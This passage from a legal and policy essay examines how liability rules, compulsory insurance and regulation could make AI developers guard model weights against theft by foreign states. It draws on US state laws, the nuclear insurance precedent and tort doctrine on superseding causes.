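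New York's RAISE Act creates no private right of action (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law includes a duty to address weight security (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), but only the Attorney General can enforce the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). In California, employees who suffer retaliation for reporting dangers can sue, but the public cannot. The American penalties are also too small to change the hypothetical developer's decision, since even $3 million is only 1% of the cost of its extra security.

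The state laws could matter more in ordinary negligence suits. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a defendant violated a statute meant to protect people from the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability" for harm from AI, but the statute preserves victims' existing remedies. It also requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. If a framework promised that two people would approve every access to the weights, and a thief succeeded because one person could approve access alone, the victim could point to a breach of the statute as well as a broken promise.

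This route has two weaknesses. Developers write the frameworks themselves, so they can make vague or modest promises, which are harder to break. Under SB 53, the risk of a massive cyberattack is catastrophic only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a developer could argue that the legislature did not have in mind an attack directed by a foreign state's officers.

The EU's duty is broader because it requires adequate protection, whatever the developer has promised. The AI Act's preamble mentions model theft and the security of model weights. Victims would still have to sue under national law, and countries differ on whether a breach of such a duty supports a claim for damages.

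California came close to imposing a similar duty with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its final version also required reasonable cybersecurity in light of the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" (skilled, patient hackers who usually work for states). A court could have compared a developer's security plan with those of similar developers to judge whether it had taken reasonable care. Victims could not have sued under the bill, but the Attorney General could have sought damages and punitive damages. For violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety, the Attorney General could also have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model.

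Negligence suits also give developers a reason not to look too hard for their own weaknesses. Ramakrishnan warns that a record of known dangers gives victims' lawyers evidence and may expose the company to punitive damages. If a security team reports an unguarded route to the weights and managers decline to pay for the repair, the report is such a record. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability would not solve this, because proof of culpability would still raise the damages. He therefore wants government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. Ramakrishnan, van der Merwe and their colleagues would choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

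## The case for compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would provide money for victims even if the developer went bankrupt. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers could also prevent some catastrophes by making AI developers more careful.

Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance and related services for AI. He states that AIUC did not fund the research, which the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported. AIUC could still gain from a law requiring developers to buy insurance, although the broad mandate Trout opposes would probably bring it more customers than the narrow one he favours.

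### When insurance reduces harm

Insurance tends to make people less careful because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers try to counter it by charging careful customers less, inspecting them, making them bear part of each loss and refusing to cover those who skip basic precautions. If these efforts increase care more than moral hazard reduces it, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect".

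Suppose the hypothetical developer, with its 5% yearly chance of a theft, took less care once it had insurance and let the chance rise to 6%. Insurance would then reduce the danger overall only if the insurer's inspections and conditions brought the chance below 5%. A fall to 4% would be enough, but a fall to only 5.5% would leave a theft more likely than it was without insurance.

The evidence that insurers reduce harm is mixed. Trout cites an American study in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average. Studies of pollution insurance suggest that it reduces rare disasters, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but sometimes increases small, frequent pollution. Trout concedes that few studies can show how much insurance itself changed behaviour.

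*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC's co-founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, makes a more commercial argument. It points to the fire insurers of eighteenth-century Philadelphia, which encouraged people to build in brick, and argues that small AI companies already need insurance to win business customers and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. This works for faults that customers worry about. A bank that buys a chatbot cares whether it gives wrong answers, but has much less reason to pay extra to stop a foreign state from stealing the model and using it to attack somebody else. Trout's own framework supports this distinction, because he finds that insurers can improve matters most in catastrophes that hurt people outside the market, and thinks developers will not voluntarily buy enough cover for those.

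### What insurers might correct at AI developers

An insurer can improve on the existing level of care only if something has kept it too low. Trout finds several candidates at the leading AI developers:

- They are racing for market share, and preventing a rare catastrophe wins few customers.
- Safety research costs a developer money at the start, and rivals can then copy the results.
- A disaster at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did for nuclear power, so each company has a reason to leave the expense of caution to the others.
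- Governments may rescue an important industry or pay for the emergency response.
- Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, and the one that most underestimates the danger may push ahead fastest.
- Some developers could not pay for the harm they caused.

Trout had expected the last of these, inability to pay, to matter most, but he changed his mind. He asked whether developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could. OpenAI and Anthropic might be able to raise the money from investors, but many start-ups would probably go bankrupt. However, a stolen model that helped someone build a biological weapon could do far more than $20 billion of damage, and inability to pay would then matter at many more companies.

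Most of Trout's list concerns research on making models safe, but much of it also applies to guarding weights. Strict access controls slow down engineers in a race, and every developer could use a better device for limiting how fast data leaves a server, regardless of who paid to invent it. Theft fits his theory less well because he limits it to accidents, as opposed to deliberate attacks, and writes that "Insurers will never replace the police." A theft is a deliberate attack, though from the developer's side it is an accident. Trout accepts that insurers have more trouble reducing losses that criminals cause, partly because criminals change their methods and partly because better security at one company can send them to another.

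Compulsory insurance would at least not attract the thief. Kidnappers may prefer victims with ransom insurance because the insurer's money goes to the kidnappers, but a state that steals weights gets nothing from a policy that compensates the people harmed.

### Trout's design

Trout would require only the few frontier AI developers to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Each policy would cover about $2 billion or more, so that the insurer had enough at stake to study the danger before anything went wrong. He warns against requiring many AI companies to buy modest policies for every kind of harm, because insurers would exclude catastrophes, or sell cheap cover and wait to learn about the risk from claims.

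The mandate would also forbid some of the exclusions that insurers normally insist on. Trout's examples are exclusions for failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and widespread failures of AI agents. He does not include war-like acts, although he says that existing policies almost certainly exclude those too. If a legislature forbade only the exclusions he lists, the required policy might pay nothing when a foreign government used a model it had stolen.

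Developers could not satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that a firm owns and that covers only that firm. Google and Microsoft already use captives for other risks. A captive's premiums stay within the group, and its inspectors answer to the company they inspect. Smaller developers could not insure themselves this way, so allowing captives would also put them at a disadvantage.

If captives were barred, developers might not be able to buy enough cover. Insurers told Trout that they would probably not sell much more than $500 million of it. He would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. The leading developers would insure one another, lend the mutual their engineers and share the cost of safety research. Since they would all pay for a disaster at any one of them, each would have a reason to press the others to be careful. If they refused to form a mutual,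 the state could compel insurance companies to provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects this to cost developers more and do less to prevent losses.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) proposes a different order for these steps. The government would first encourage developers to form a mutual, and would make insurance compulsory only if that failed. He notes that American law already protects insurers from many antitrust claims, though a mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a rival.

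The rules on liability come from an earlier paper. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Liability for them would be:

- strict, so that developers pay for the danger they create and nobody has to argue about fault
- capped, so that insurers know the most they could owe and premiums stay affordable
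- exclusive to the developer, so that victims have one party to sue and insurers do not have to reserve money for the same accident under several companies' policies

The cap would be well above what a developer could pay from its own assets. Trout suggests that raising it far beyond $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. In his 2025 article, he takes liability law mostly as given but still concludes that insurance works best when liability is clear and strict.

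Exclusive liability has a drawback in cases of theft. Developers often keep weights in data centres that another company runs. If the thief got in through that company's mistake, victims could not sue the company, and its incentive to be careful would depend on its contract with the developer.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

If courts decided that a foreign state's crime ended the developer's responsibility, a liability insurer would have no claims to pay after a theft. It could sell the compulsory policy for almost nothing and would have no reason to send an inspector.

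The hypothetical developer shows how much depends on the size of the liability and the policy. Its extra security, which would lower the chance of a theft from 5% to 4%, pays for itself only if premiums fall by more than $280 million a year. The table gives the insurer's expected payments, which a well-informed insurer would use to set the premium, for a theft that does $50 billion of harm to outsiders:

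| What the insurer must cover | Present security, millions of dollars a year | Better security | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full $50 billion | 2,500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| The first $20 billion | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| The first $2 billion | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Nothing, because the developer is not liable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only full cover produces a premium discount large enough to motivate better security. With a $2 billion policy, the developer would still owe the other $48 billion, and that liability could supply the missing incentive if the developer had the money to pay. If it did not, better security would depend on the insurer requiring it as a condition of cover.

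A mutual might hesitate to require this security, because its owners would each have to spend $300 million on it and the mutual would save only $20 million a year in claims for each of them. A joint underwriting association would not pay for the security, so it could be more demanding. Trout's preference for a mutual therefore makes most sense if the policies are very large, or if the members fear for the industry's reputation as much as he expects.

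An insurer's incentives also depend on the kind of liability. Under a negligence rule, an insurer can reduce its payments by preventing thefts or by making carelessness harder to prove. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence against it, so the company learned less about how to prevent another attack. Trout also warns that an insurer covering the whole industry might discourage research that would raise the usual standard of security, because courts would then expect more of all its customers. Neither tactic would help insurers much under strict liability.

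### The nuclear precedent

Trout bases much of his plan on how the United States insured nuclear power. In the 1950s private insurers would not cover American reactors, and companies would not build them without protection from enormous claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators buy insurance and promised government money for claims above that coverage. The government later withdrew most of that funding commitment and made the industry cover more of the risk.

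The scheme now has two main layers. Since 2024 the operator of a large reactor has had to carry about $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a 5% surcharge, in yearly instalments of no more than about $25 million. The country has about 95 reactors, so the two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

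The AI industry has far fewer companies to share a loss. If five developers had to raise the same $16 billion, each would owe more than $3 billion, possibly just after a theft had frightened their investors. Trout accepts that pooling does not work well for rare and enormous losses, and he values the insurer mainly for its efforts to prevent them.

American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, provides the first layer. According to Trout, the pool's nuclear engineers regularly inspect the plants, share their reports with the operators and recommend improvements. The inspections also produce an "Engineering Rating Factor" that raises or lowers each plant's premium. Insurers seem to have understood the danger fairly well even with little data. By the 1970s they estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right, while a government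 report estimated one per 20,000 years.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened even though the plant's operator had liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers. Trout replies that nobody can know how many such accidents would have happened without that insurance pool. He gives more credit to two bodies that the industry set up after the accident. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and grades plants. It once helped to force out a company's senior executives by telling the company's board and the federal regulator that its warnings had been ignored. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums.

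The nuclear industry's mutual insurer supports Trout's plan less than it appears to, because it mainly insures operators against damage to their own plants. American Nuclear Insurers has the monopoly on compulsory cover for harm to outsiders, and it resembles the joint underwriting association that Trout ranks second. Federal regulators can also close a dangerous plant, so it is hard to tell how much of the industry's improved safety record is due to insurers.

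The second layer, which Congress added in 1975, gave every operator a share in the cost of any other operator's accident. Yet Trout observes that operators did little to police one another until the Three Mile Island accident had happened and they were paying premiums in advance. The prospect of a future bill seems to have had little effect on them, which is a reason to prefer yearly premiums to a promise to divide the loss afterwards.

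### Stolen nuclear material

The 1963 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage makes the operator of a nuclear installation strictly liable and normally protects everyone else from being sued. The operator can remain liable for damage caused by stolen material. Under Article VI of the original text, victims ordinarily have ten years after a nuclear incident to bring a claim, but if the material was stolen, the period ends no later than twenty years after the theft. If material was stolen in 2000 and caused an incident in 2015, the victims would have until 2020 to sue. A 1997 protocol changed the time limits for the countries that joined it.

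Article IV excuses the operator when the damage is directly due to armed conflict, hostilities, civil war or insurrection. The Price-Anderson Act likewise excludes claims arising from an act of war.

A similar rule for weights would settle some cases but leave the most serious in doubt. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model in peacetime and criminals later used it to poison a water supply, the developer would be liable. If the foreign state used the model to shut down power stations during a war, the developer would probably owe nothing. If a state that was not openly at war used the model for sabotage, lawyers could argue for years about whether the attack counted as hostilities, and so whether the developer was liable.

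The twenty-year time limit would also need to be shorter. It makes sense for material that stays radioactive for centuries, but a model may be obsolete within a few years. A shorter period would still cover most of the danger, and it would make the insurer's risk easier to estimate. The period would have to run from the theft of the weights, even if the thief went on training them. Otherwise, the thief's improvements could extend the developer's liability indefinitely.

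### What an underwriter would inspect

An underwriter, the person who decides whether to insure a risk and at what price, could examine a developer's defences much as the nuclear engineers examine a reactor. RAND's security levels already supply a list of measures to look for, and the underwriter could test most of them directly:

| Measure | RAND level | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on servers only | SL2 | List every copy and search staff laptops for others |
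| Software interfaces that make copying hard | SL3 | Give a hired intruder an employee's account and see what they can copy |
| Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | SL4 | Try to send out a file as large as the weights |
| Stored weights on an isolated network | SL5 | Inspect the site for any connection to another network |

The underwriter would also want to know how many people can reach the weights, whether any one of them can approve access alone, and whether the logs recorded the hired intruder. An annual questionnaire would not be enough. Trout notes that cyber insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously and to require basic controls such as multifactor login.

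Among published standards, RAND's upper levels and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* directly address theft of weights by a state. AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1, is meant to reassure businesses that buy AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. A company could run a reliable agent on a model whose weights were poorly guarded, so an underwriter could learn little from the agent's certificate about whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the model.

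Even after a thorough inspection, an underwriter would know only which defences a developer had, and would still have to guess how much each one lowered the chance of a theft. Trout argues that insurers can manage without precise prices by refusing to cover developers that lack certain measures and charging more to companies that do more of the risky activity. For weights, the premium might rise with each dangerous model and each data centre that holds a copy. This would discourage unnecessary copies, but it would not reward a developer for guarding the remaining ones better.

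Trout is also hopeful because insurers can test AI systems cheaply and because, in his view, AI risks mostly lack the intelligent opponent that makes cyber risk so changeable, but weight theft does involve such an opponent. A state that learned which defences insurers required could look for a way around them, and the inspection reports would also be worth stealing.

### Proposals so far

Trout's mandate remains a proposal, and no American state appears to require AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, proposed private regulatory organisations for AI. Trout doubts that government needs to intervene for ordinary product failures, since companies already buy and sell cover for those.

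Supporters of compulsory insurance also disagree about how much of a loss the developer should pay before the insurer does. Trout would accept a policy that starts paying after the developer has covered a comparatively small part. He reports that Weil would have it start only once the developer had exhausted its own assets, to limit moral hazard. Weil's version would put more of a rich developer's own money at risk, but the insurer would expect to pay less often and so would have less reason to inspect the developer.

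## The case against relying on liability or insurance

Some critics of relying on liability and insurance to protect against weight theft expect lawsuits and premiums to have little effect on developers, so they want regulators to set security requirements before anything goes wrong. Others regard a developer robbed by a foreign intelligence service as a victim and think its government should have defended it.

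### Insurers between the courts and the developer

Companies usually buy insurance against new kinds of liability. Schwarcz and Wolff build their case for regulation on this point in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025). The threat of a lawsuit gives an insured developer little reason to improve its security unless doing so lowers its premium.

Daniel Schwarcz teaches insurance law at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff studies cybersecurity policy at the Fletcher School. They argue that liability did little to improve cybersecurity because most cyber insurers base premiums on a customer's revenue and industry. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same. Companies hide their failures, so insurers have few past incidents to learn from. Judging an AI system takes expertise that most insurers lack, and an insurer that insists on a thorough inspection may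 lose the customer to a rival that sends only a questionnaire. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so an insurer might demand the wrong ones.

If an insurer covered the hypothetical developer for the full $50 billion of harm to outsiders and charged it $2.5 billion a year based on its revenue, extra security would make a theft less likely without lowering the premium. The developer would save only $20 million of its own expected losses, so it would again decline to spend $300 million on the security. Liability would then compensate the victims without preventing any thefts.

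This argument fits the thousands of ordinary businesses that buy cyber insurance better than it fits a handful of frontier developers. An insurer that collected $2.5 billion a year from one customer could afford to send engineers. The argument also assumes that developers can get insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff report that many cyber insurers now exclude state-sponsored attacks. If AI insurers did the same, a developer would pay for the harm from a state's theft out of its own assets, so liability would give it a direct reason to improve its security, at least up to the value of those assets.

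Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated. They note that existing policies already cover some of this liability without mentioning AI, and they expect specialised cover to grow as cyber insurance did when it became a $16.6 billion business in the United States. That answers the fear that nobody will sell the insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that the cyber insurance market grew, but argue that it did not make its customers safer.

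Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) concede in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that regulators would face many of the same difficulties. They too would have to decide which safeguards to require without good evidence. But regulators can compel companies to report incidents, which would give everyone better evidence later. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after federal officials gathered experts to discuss how insurers might improve security. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore welcome California's SB 53, which lets both developers and the public report dangerous incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The law would still produce little evidence about theft, because its duty to report stolen weights is so narrow.

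### Oversight before the harm

Ramakrishnan also concludes that tort law is inadequate by itself, although he defends negligence as the best form of it. He argues that liability discourages developers from looking for their own weaknesses and can make a company in trouble more reckless. If a theft leaves a developer facing claims it cannot pay, the trial may be years away, and in the meantime the developer might rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive. Already facing bankruptcy, it would have little more to lose from a second disaster. It might also put copies of its weights in more data centres to serve more customers, which would give thieves more targets.

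Ramakrishnan suggests several ways legislatures could strengthen tort law. A developer that lost a lawsuit might owe extra damages if it had failed to investigate the harm or to hire independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, a developer's directors might be personally liable for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had used. This last proposal would help victims of a theft most, because the missing precaution would only have to be a plausible cause of the harm. The victim described earlier, who could show only a 20% chance that better security would have stopped the thief, would lose under the ordinary standard of proof but might win under this one.

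Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough, so he wants the law to require outside checks on developers' work before anyone is hurt. In a September 2024 Wall Street Journal article, he had favoured building on tort law and thought detailed regulation might be premature because AI models had not yet shown highly dangerous abilities. By 2026 he believed these abilities were appearing.

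### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) offers a general way to choose between liability and safety regulation. It compares them on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether those responsible can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability works best when the company knows more than the authorities, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company. With weight theft, the developer knows more about the burden of a precaution (B in Hand's test for negligence), because it knows how its network is built and how much money and working time a new defence would take. The government knows more about the probability of a theft (P), because its intelligence agencies know more about what foreign spies can do and which companies they are pursuing. Neither could set the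 right level of security without the other's help. A regulator with access to secret intelligence could warn developers or raise its requirements when the danger grew, whereas a jury would learn about the danger only after the harm, if at all.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to favour regulation. If the hypothetical developer had only $10 billion in assets, it could never pay more than that in damages for a theft. Under strict liability, the extra security would then reduce its expected payments by $100 million a year. It would also save the developer $20 million on its own losses, but the $120 million total is far below the $300 million price. The developer would need at least $28 billion in assets for the extra security to be worth buying.

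Ramakrishnan points out that a negligence rule works better against this problem. If juries inferred causation from carelessness, a developer with $10 billion and poor security would expect to pay $500 million a year. It would buy the security because doing so would eliminate that entire expense. The advantage shrinks if courts are unpredictable, because the developer might spend the money and still lose the lawsuit. A regulator could order the developer to buy the security even if the developer had few assets.

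Lawsuits are also unlikely after many thefts. A foreign intelligence service can steal a model and use it for years without anyone outside noticing. Even after an attack, the victim may not find out that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses a model to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. The victim would see the program but might never learn how the attacker produced it. Regulation does not depend on catching the thief, because an inspector can find an unguarded route to the weights before anyone uses it.

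Liability usually costs less to administer than regulation, because courts act only after someone is harmed, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless companies alike. That advantage could disappear for the most dangerous model weights. So few companies hold them that a small agency could inspect every one, whereas the lawsuits after a serious attack could involve millions of victims and years of argument about secret evidence. The agency's main difficulty would be hiring people who understood the developers' systems, since the developers could pay them far more.

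On these four points, weight theft looks like a case for regulation, like the serious health and environmental hazards that Shavell thought the law should restrict directly. But in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found that regulators do not reduce risk by the right amount either, because they lack knowledge, and that using liability and regulation together is often best.

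If the hypothetical developer's extra security cost $600 million a year instead of $300 million, it would cost more than the $520 million a year it saves society. A regulator that underestimated the cost might require it anyway, wasting $80 million a year. A regulator that did not know about a cheaper and better defence would not require it, and a developer that had already passed inspection would have little reason to install it. Liability would give the developer a reason, even where no agency exists or its staff do not understand the technology. It also compensates victims, which a security rule cannot do. A sensible combination would require a minimum level of security and hold developers liable for negligence even if they meet it.

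### The developer as a victim

The other objection to liability is that it is unfair to the developer. When a foreign state steals a model, it commits a crime against the developer, and governments normally take responsibility for defending people against foreign states. A city expects its factories to have fences and sprinklers, but not missile defenses. A developer cannot impose sanctions or expel diplomats, and American law forbids it to break into the thief's computers in response. Strict liability would therefore make the developer pay for the harms of a theft that it lacks some of the means to prevent. RAND's view that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community supports this conclusion.

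If nothing the developer could do would stop the thief, liability cannot prevent the theft by improving the developer's defences. It could still lead the developer to keep fewer models that are dangerous, but people who see the developer as a victim think liability would punish the wrong party. The thief would have taken the developer's most valuable property, and courts in the developer's own country would then make the developer pay for the harm the thief caused. A rival company in a country without such a rule would not face this expense.

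Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, is mainly concerned about that expense in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argues that American innovation has flourished where the law limited liability, and cites Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and the internet. Software has largely escaped tort law, and he fears that broad liability could halt its growth. However, he does not expect the courts to leave AI alone, so he considers several compromises. Developers might receive a safe harbour from lawsuits in return for accepting a regulator or following agreed best practices. They might also let AI systems negotiate contracts that divide the risk between developer and customer.

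Contracts could do almost nothing about weight theft, because neither the thief nor the thief's victims have agreed to anything. A reader of Hyperdimensional made this objection more generally, replying that the hard question in AI liability concerns a careless developer and an injured stranger. Ball says his contracts would probably not deal with catastrophes, and accepts that liability does little to prevent them, since managers tend not to think about such enormous losses. For catastrophes he suggests collective insurance on the nuclear model, or one of his compromises, with technical standards written specifically for catastrophic risks.

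A developer whose model weights are stolen is a victim, but it may also have been careless towards the people the stolen model harms. A pharmacist who leaves the morphine cupboard open is likewise a victim of the thief who empties it, and has been careless towards whoever takes the drug. A negligence rule would require the developer to take reasonable care, even if that would not keep out a foreign state. The cybersecurity clause in California's SB 1047, for example, would have required protection appropriate to the risk, although some critics read it as making developers answer for whatever malicious attackers did. A developer with appropriate protection would have complied even if a state had breached it.

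American nuclear regulation already divides responsibility for security between companies and the government. Since 1967, reactor operators have not had to design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, but they must keep armed guards who can repel a defined force of saboteurs. A similar rule for AI might make developers responsible for defences up to SL4 and the government responsible for defending against the top-priority operations of leading states.

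An exemption from liability would have to depend on how hard the theft was, not on who carried it out, because intelligence services use easy methods when those work. An exemption for all thefts by states would excuse a developer even if the state had guessed an administrator's password, which an amateur could also have done.

Moving the duty to the government would also leave victims with fewer people to sue. Weil (2024) notes in *The Limits of Liability* that the law shields many governments from liability, and that their officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages. A foreign state that stole the weights would usually be immune in American courts too. A public fund could compensate victims instead. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to the amount of their insurance and created a fund that paid victims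 about $7 billion. A similar fund would help people harmed by a stolen model, but because taxpayers would finance it, it would give developers no reason to protect their weights.

### Safe harbours, shields and pre-emption

California considered a safe harbour for AI developers but removed it from SB 813 before Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026. Earlier drafts would have let private bodies certify AI models as safe. Under one draft, the law firm Pillsbury explained, a certificate would have given the developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, unless the harm came from intentional misconduct. A later draft, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), weakened this to a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to disprove.

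Either version could have applied to stolen weights, with odd results, because protection depended on whether the model was certified when the victim was hurt, not when it was stolen. A developer that carelessly lost its weights in March and had the model certified in June could have claimed protection against a lawsuit over an attack in September. Victims might have replied that the thief's copy was no longer the certified model, especially if the thief had trained it further.

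The law as signed contains no safe harbour. It requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up, by January 2028, a system for approving independent organisations that assess AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the statute, the fact that a developer had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from its "development, modification, or use" of a model. That list doesn't mention storing a model, so it is unclear whether the clause covers a claim about badly guarded weights. This should matter little, because a court could probably consider a security audit under the ordinary rules of evidence. The audit would help a careful developer only if it had examined how the weights were protected, rather than just testing the model's answers.

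A liability shield goes further than a safe harbour if it protects developers without requiring good security. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI supported, would have protected frontier developers from liability for catastrophic harm if they published reports on their safety and security and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A developer that published its reports but left its weights poorly guarded through ordinary carelessness could have argued that it owed the victims nothing.

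Congress could remove state claims altogether by overriding, or pre-empting, state law, though no federal statute appears to have done this for AI by December 2026. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot abolish the right to sue for negligence. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Such conduct plainly includes an attack with stolen weights. Victims could argue that compensation is not a penalty, but if Congress adopted the recommendation and courts read the law broadly, they would lose their claims even against a careless developer.

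A complete shield would again leave the hypothetical developer with too little reason to buy the extra security. One in five of the thefts it then suffered would have been preventable, but the shield would protect it from liability for all of them. A safe harbour that required the extra security would avoid this, because the developer would buy the security to gain the protection. Outsiders would still bear an expected loss of $2 billion a year, as they would under a negligence rule. The developer would know in advance what it had to do, but would have no reason to do more until somebody updated the standard.

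## Whether a foreign state's crime cuts off the developer's liability

Even if no legislature shields developers, a developer could ask a court to dismiss the victims' claims on the ground that a foreign state caused the harm. A superseding cause is a later event that ends the first wrongdoer's responsibility. If theft by a state always counted as one, victims would lose no matter how careless the developer had been. Strict liability would not help them, because it also requires legal causation.

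### When a crime excuses a careless defendant

Under section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who carelessly gives a criminal an opportunity is not liable for the crime unless he realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under section 449, if the likelihood of a crime is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not excuse him. For example, a landlord who never mends the front-door lock, which is there to keep burglars out, cannot escape liability by pointing out that a burglar, not he, attacked the tenant.

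Section 442 lists considerations for deciding whether a later event is a superseding cause. They include whether the event caused a different kind of harm than would be expected, whether it looks extraordinary in hindsight, whether it arose independently of the situation the defendant created, and how culpable the third party was. A developer would stress that an attack by a foreign state is extraordinary and gravely wrongful, while the victims would rely on Section 449.

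Under Section 19 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010), conduct can be careless because it foreseeably permits somebody else's misconduct. Under Section 34, when another person's independent act also helped to cause the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that results from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. For example, a hunter who hands a loaded gun to a child is liable if the child shoots somebody, but not if the child drops the gun on her own toe.

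If a thief used a stolen model to design a pathogen, the resulting infections would be one of the main risks that make poor security careless. Suppose instead that a hospital in the thief's country used the copy to read X-rays and it missed a tumour. The patient would not have relied on that copy if the developer had guarded its weights properly, but the developer would owe the patient nothing, because nobody guards weights to prevent missed tumours abroad.

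States word their tests differently. The Tenth Circuit (2004) explained that under Oklahoma law, a later event cuts off liability if it was unforeseeable and caused the injury completely independently of the original carelessness. A theft through a gap that the developer carelessly left open would not meet the second condition.

### What the judge decides and what the jury decides

A defendant can raise a third party's crime at two points in a negligence case. It can argue that it had no duty to protect the victim from such a crime, which is a question for the judge. It can also argue that the crime falls outside the scope of its liability, which usually goes to the jury. (Older cases call the scope of liability "proximate cause".)

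If the judge finds no duty, the case can end before the victims see any of the developer's internal documents. The ruling would probably also protect other developers, because judges decide duty largely on policy grounds and for whole classes of cases. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment on Section 19 that supports having judges decide duty this way where ordinary business might lead to someone else's misconduct. A striking roadside display may distract some drivers, and some car buyers will drive badly, but judges have been reluctant to send every such claim to a jury. Courts have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences.

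Judges can also decide the scope of liability themselves, without the jury, if no reasonable juror could find for the victim. They did both in the fertiliser-bomb cases.

### Fertiliser bombs

On 26 February 1993, terrorists bombed the garage beneath the World Trade Center in New York, killing six people. The building's owner, the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, sued companies that it said had made the fertiliser in the bomb. It argued that they could have made ammonium nitrate far harder to detonate, at little cost, by mixing in 5% to 10% of another fertiliser. The patent on this method had expired in 1985, so any manufacturer could use it free, and several European countries had already banned or restricted the more dangerous kinds of ammonium nitrate.

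In *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the Port Authority's suit. It held that the manufacturers owed the Port Authority no duty, because they had lawfully sold raw materials that became explosive only after the terrorists added other chemicals. It also held that the bombing was a superseding cause, because no reasonable jury could find that earlier incidents made it more than "a remote or theoretical possibility". Those incidents were an accidental explosion in Texas 50 years earlier, a bombing at an American university almost 30 years earlier and scattered attacks abroad.

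The manufacturers' own knowledge of those incidents did not change the result, because the test under New Jersey law is what a reasonable manufacturer would have expected given the industry's general experience. New York law was even less favourable to the Port Authority. The court cited a case in which somebody had put cyanide in Tylenol capsules. The manufacturer had no duty to design its product to prevent such tampering, even though the same thing had happened four years earlier.

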